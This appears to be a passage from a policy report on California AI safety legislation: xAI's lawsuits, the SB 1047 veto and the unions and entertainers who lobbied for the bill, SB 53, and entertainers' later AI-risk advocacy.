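On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, a September 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover details such as the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted work or personal information. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025).

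The company made two main arguments, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, examined for the Institute for Law & AI:

- Information about training data is a trade secret and therefore property, so forcing a company to publish it amounts to taking property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- A compulsory summary is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts usually allow the government to require "purely factual and non-controversial" disclosures, and xAI wants them to confine that rule to advertising or to speech that proposes a sale.

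Sokhansanj thought the property claim faced a practical difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly general summaries without apparent harm. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI would have to show why its own summary would reveal more.

Sokhansanj warned that if the courts accepted the speech claim, it would call into question many other transparency rules, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 is better protected against the property claim, because it lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish.

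xAI has not won so far. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026). xAI appealed. The federal appeals court for the western states heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

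xAI has also sued Colorado. On 9 April 2026 it asked a court to block the Colorado AI Act, again on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association. That act deals mainly with discrimination by high-risk systems.

Neither lawsuit strictly contradicts Musk's post of August 2024, since a person can want safety tests for dangerous models and still object to publishing training data or to Colorado's rules on discrimination. But SB 1047 would also have required companies to publish safety protocols and audit reports, and the speech argument in the California case could be used against such requirements, whether state or federal. Preemption, by contrast, would take power from the states but leave Congress free to regulate.

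### SpaceX and the White House accord

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. That is why reports differ on which of the two joined the voluntary safety accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* describes Musk as representing SpaceX at the White House meeting, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names xAI as the signatory.

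*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". On 3 December, Reuters reported that SpaceX and the other five had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

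The bill Musk endorsed in 2024 would also have required outside audits, but the attorney general could have enforced that requirement in court. A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no legal penalty, although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

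## The unions, advocacy groups and entertainers who wrote to Newsom in September 2024, and the veto

Musk had little standing with Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor who would decide whether to sign SB 1047. Many of those who wrote to Newsom in September 2024 had more, including unions, feminist groups, and film and television stars who had campaigned for him or given him money.

### Why the organisations supported the bill

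SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, sent the most closely watched letter. The Verge published it with two others in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom*. The union correctly described SB 1047 as a bill about testing for disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. But it based its argument on its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, which the bill did not address. It called SB 1047 "a measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public.

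The union's legislation tracker listed 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, mostly on digital replicas (computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or appearance), deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

The actors' strike of 2023 helps explain this. It lasted 118 days, and the studios' use of AI was perhaps the hardest issue to settle. The union won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it. Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor and union board member who had helped negotiate the deal, told The Verge that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine". He said they were so vocal because they had learned early how much AI would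 change.

The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has about 500,000 members, said experts' warnings had prompted it to act. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women", and reminded Newsom that women had voted for him "time and time again". Nunes told The Verge she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account. Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for safeguards.

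Both groups compared AI to social media, which governments had left alone until the damage was hard to undo. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, made the same comparison and told Newsom he had a rare chance to "get out ahead of an emerging threat". It added that Congress "can't or they won't" act on privacy and gun safety. The comparison is a good argument for regulating early but a weaker one for SB 1047, because the harms people usually blame on social media, such as damage to children's mental health, were not critical harms under the bill.

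The voice actors' association NAVA (2024) and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI later challenged in court. They wanted both bills to make AI companies more transparent and accountable. They mentioned a faked recording of Kamala Harris's voice but did not mention catastrophic risks.

The Verge also named the service workers' union SEIU, with nearly two million members, and the Latino Community Foundation as supporters, but did not report either group's reasons. The foundation could cite its own poll of Latino voters. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, added the California Federation of Labor Unions, the food workers' union UFCW and the Iron Workers in their press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill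 SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), also without giving reasons. The release reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September.

### The Artists for Safe AI letter

On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. The Verge called it the first organised celebrity effort for AI regulation that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests.

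The signers praised AI's "dazzling potential" but warned that grave threats from it were no longer science fiction. They quoted current and former employees of leading AI companies who feared that powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or help them attack critical infrastructure. They argued that SB 1047 would put in place the safeguards these employees wanted, and cited the 77 percent support in the sponsors' May poll.

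The entertainers told Newsom, "We are your supporters. We voted for you," and said they wanted to go on believing he would stand up for everyone, not only for "a few Silicon Valley giants". Mark Hamill, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams had backed Newsom when he faced a recall election in 2021, and Abrams gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him.

Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay and Judd Apatow also signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). So did SAG-AFTRA president Fran Drescher, chief negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, secretary-treasurer Joely Fisher and 12 members of the union's national board. Five days later, the bill's sponsors said more than 180 artists supported it.

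Accounts differ on who organised the letter. An anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers had written it. Dean Ball, the critic who helped write the September poll, said that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited the actors. Both may be right. The sponsors were certainly looking for famous supporters, since the campaign page *Help spread the word!* offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback to any influencer willing to record a short video. This was ordinary campaigning, but it means the number of videos and signatures doesn't measure spontaneous concern.

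### The two performer bills

A week before the letter, on 17 September, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles and signed two bills the union had fought for. SAG-AFTRA described what each one did:

- AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work. It targets deals that don't reasonably specify how the company will use the replica, where the performer had no lawyer or union.
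- AB 1836 requires the consent of a dead performer's estate before anyone uses a digital replica of that person's voice or likeness, and removes earlier exemptions for film and television.

AB 2602 also applies to existing contracts, so performers can back out of vague terms they have already signed, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws to protect actors against unauthorized use of AI*.

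The Verge's *California Governor Newsom Signs AI Digital Replica Bills* suggested on the day of the signings that they "may bode well" for SB 1047. A week later, the anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt "Newsom has played them". They suspected he had signed the smaller bills with great fanfare to make the public think he had dealt with AI, and planned to veto "the big one". Others still trusted him to sign SB 1047.

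This suspicion rests on one unnamed source, and Newsom publicly voiced his doubts about SB 1047 the same week, which would be odd if he were trying to mislead its supporters. He did later use the smaller bills as a defence, pointing in his veto message to "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. That suggests he saw their political value, but not that he signed them for that reason, since SAG-AFTRA had lobbied for the performer bills on their own merits.

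### Did the actors know what they were supporting?

In a post that Astral Codex Ten quoted after the veto, Ball wrote that the actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI" and that some dismissed it altogether. He said they had "a more generalized dislike of technology in general and AI in particular" and would support anything that hurt AI. His larger fear was that an alliance with unions and other critics of the industry could turn the AI safety movement, which he regarded as mostly friendly to technology, into "just another generic left-wing cause".

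The comedian Adam Conover is the best example for Ball's side. In a video supporting the bill, Conover called himself "a big critic of AI" and said that much of the talk of a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing". But he then said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. These views are consistent, because SB 1047 also covered people using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, which someone can worry about without believing in a robot uprising.

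Sean Astin, who played Sam in *The Lord of the Rings*, is a better example for the other side. He sent Newsom a detailed personal letter arguing that SB 1047 was still necessary because no other bill sought to regulate "the largest of the large language models" and the computing clusters behind them. This accurately describes how SB 1047 differed from the dozens of other AI bills before the governor, including the ones that protected actors. Astin, who had recently earned a master's degree in public administration, was not typical of the entertainers who supported the bill.

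Joseph Gordon-Levitt was also atypical. The actor had long belonged to the effective altruism movement, which helped make catastrophic AI risk a cause, and is married to Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a member of its board. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who mentioned both facts, conceded part of Ball's point about the union. He thought SAG-AFTRA's letter read as if the union would support nearly any bill against AI, but he found more specific concern about existential risk in the entertainers' letter.

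The Verge's anonymous source also said that many signers had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular provisions. If most of them had, that would answer Ball, but the source was close to the celebrities and gave no number, and nobody surveyed the signers. Ball was probably right that many knew little about the technical arguments and wrong to attribute one motive to more than a hundred people, some of whom had plainly read the bill. George, for example, told The Verge that AI did not frighten him and that he only wanted guardrails.

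### The veto

Newsom sounded undecided in an interview with the Los Angeles Times the week before the letter. He called SB 1047 the rare kind of bill where the outcome depends on "who the last person on the call was". At Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, he said he felt a "deep sense of responsibility" about the more extreme risks but feared a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. He said California dominated the AI industry and he wanted to keep it that way. He also asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he could not "solve for everything".

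Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main objections in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). First, the bill judged models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Regulating only the largest could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". Second, the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone had deployed the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Third, he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

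Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case, agreeing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and said he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to amend the text. Alexander doubted that the exemption for small models was anyone's real reason for wanting a veto, since opponents had demanded it and supporters had gladly agreed. His criticism is fair, because the objection that the bill did not go far enough supports a broader law rather than no law.

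The second objection is stronger. One of Alexander's sources took Newsom to mean that the state should regulate the companies that use AI for a particular purpose, not those that build the underlying model. Alexander answered that a terrorist who adapts a model to make a weapon won't obey California's rules, so the state can only regulate the developer. That seems right for deliberate misuse but works less well for accidents, where the company using the model may be a law-abiding hospital or power utility that the state could easily regulate.

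Supporters of the bill suspected Newsom had other motives for the veto, and the evidence for these varies. His concern for California's competitive position is documented. He voiced it at Dreamforce and opened his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and close ally of Newsom who had given $200,000 to help him survive the 2021 recall vote and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Relying partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, Alexander supposed that Newsom owed Conway favours, and that something similar "probably" applied to two other rich opponents, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. None of this shows that money changed Newsom's decision. The entertainers had given him money too, though Conway's donation was about six times Abrams's.

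*Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, a TIME article by Mark Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt, told readers to "follow the money" and blamed the veto on lobbyists hired by technology companies and investors. The two argued that safety rules would encourage innovation in safety, and compared AI to PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" that manufacturers had defended as good for the economy. They conceded that the veto might not lead to disaster soon, but likened the bill to a seat belt, which drivers wear even though they rarely crash.

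The two actors were unfair to Newsom when they wrote that he had publicly claimed the harms were not based in "science and fact". In his veto message, he had used those words for the risk-management practices he favoured, and had explicitly disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". The actors had a better case when they complained that he promised not to wait for a catastrophe and then vetoed the bill meant to prevent one.

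### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on AI policy, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its report became the basis for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
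|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if there is imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
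| CalCompute, the public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The law firm Latham & Watkins called SB 53 a "streamlined successor" to SB 1047. For a first violation, a company that spent $200 million on computing power to train a model could have owed $20 million under SB 1047, but would owe at most $1 million under SB 53.

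SB 53 also casts some doubt on one of Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had said that regulating only very large models could give the public a false sense of security, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same limit. The new bill gave companies much less to do and to fear, and experts he had chosen supported its approach. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) praised the state's new ability to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Concern about the burden on industry, and perhaps about the evidence, therefore seems to explain the veto better than concern about the danger of small models.

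The groups that had written about SB 1047 are harder to find in the campaign for SB 53. Economic Security Project, whose affiliate co-sponsored SB 53, listed "celebrities" and civil society groups among the bill's backers. StateScoop reported a letter to Newsom from a coalition that included the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had also been involved in the voice actors' letter of 2024. Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, published a coalition letter dated 24 September 2025, which stressed that SB 53 "narrowly covers the very largest companies" and again compared AI with social media. Nothing on the scale of the Artists for Safe AI letter seems to have accompanied it.

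In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA was pursuing its own concerns by sponsoring AB 412, a bill to reveal which copyrighted works developers had used to train their models (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). That October, Astin, by then the union's president, and Crabtree-Ireland praised Newsom for signing another law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*.

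### Entertainers and AI risk since 2025

The union's record in 2026 is mixed. In March, SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Other signatories include groups that campaign on extinction risk, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, as well as the AFL-CIO labour federation's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. The alliance that Ball feared had more or less formed, but with religious and conservative members as well as left-wing ones.

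The same month, the union welcomed President Trump's national framework for AI, which proposed to override state AI rules. In the statement that TheWrap quoted, the union used "strongly support" only for the framework's call for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas, so the reversal was less complete than the headline suggests in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'*. Still, the union had asked California to lead in 2024, and the plan it was now praising could have taken away the state's power to do so.

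In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, entertainment unions urged the public to stay focused on the harm AI was already doing. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) reprinted part of The Verge's report on their reaction. This fits Ball's view of the union fairly well. The union had been willing to support efforts against catastrophic risk but had not organised around them.

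Gordon-Levitt has been more persistent, though his targets have changed. In October 2025 he called Newsom "too scared" to sign a bill on chatbots for children and suggested that the governor feared the technology companies' new political action committees (TheWrap, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'*). That year he also co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI, which campaigns on pay, transparency and deepfakes in the entertainment industry but does not oppose AI itself. At a TIME dinner in September 2026 he said that, because of how AI companies were behaving, "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls on Government to Shut Down and Regulate AI Companies*).

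By then Gordon-Levitt was also a volunteer advocate for the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. Asked why anyone should listen to an actor about AI, he answered, "Don't listen to an actor", and recommended the work of the AI scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio instead. He said listening to him was "a shortcut" because he had read their work. The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026) reported that he worried about the decline of democracy and empathy, and about companies taking over the whole economy.

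AI safety groups have turned from film stars to online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this in April as a change of strategy, after a decade in which wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions. One group, the Seismic Foundation, had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, an autumn 2026 petition led by YouTube creators such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, mentions scams, deepfakes and artists competing with copies of themselves as well as the loss of human control. It calls for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements, which goes far beyond anything in SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the 2024 bill, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.
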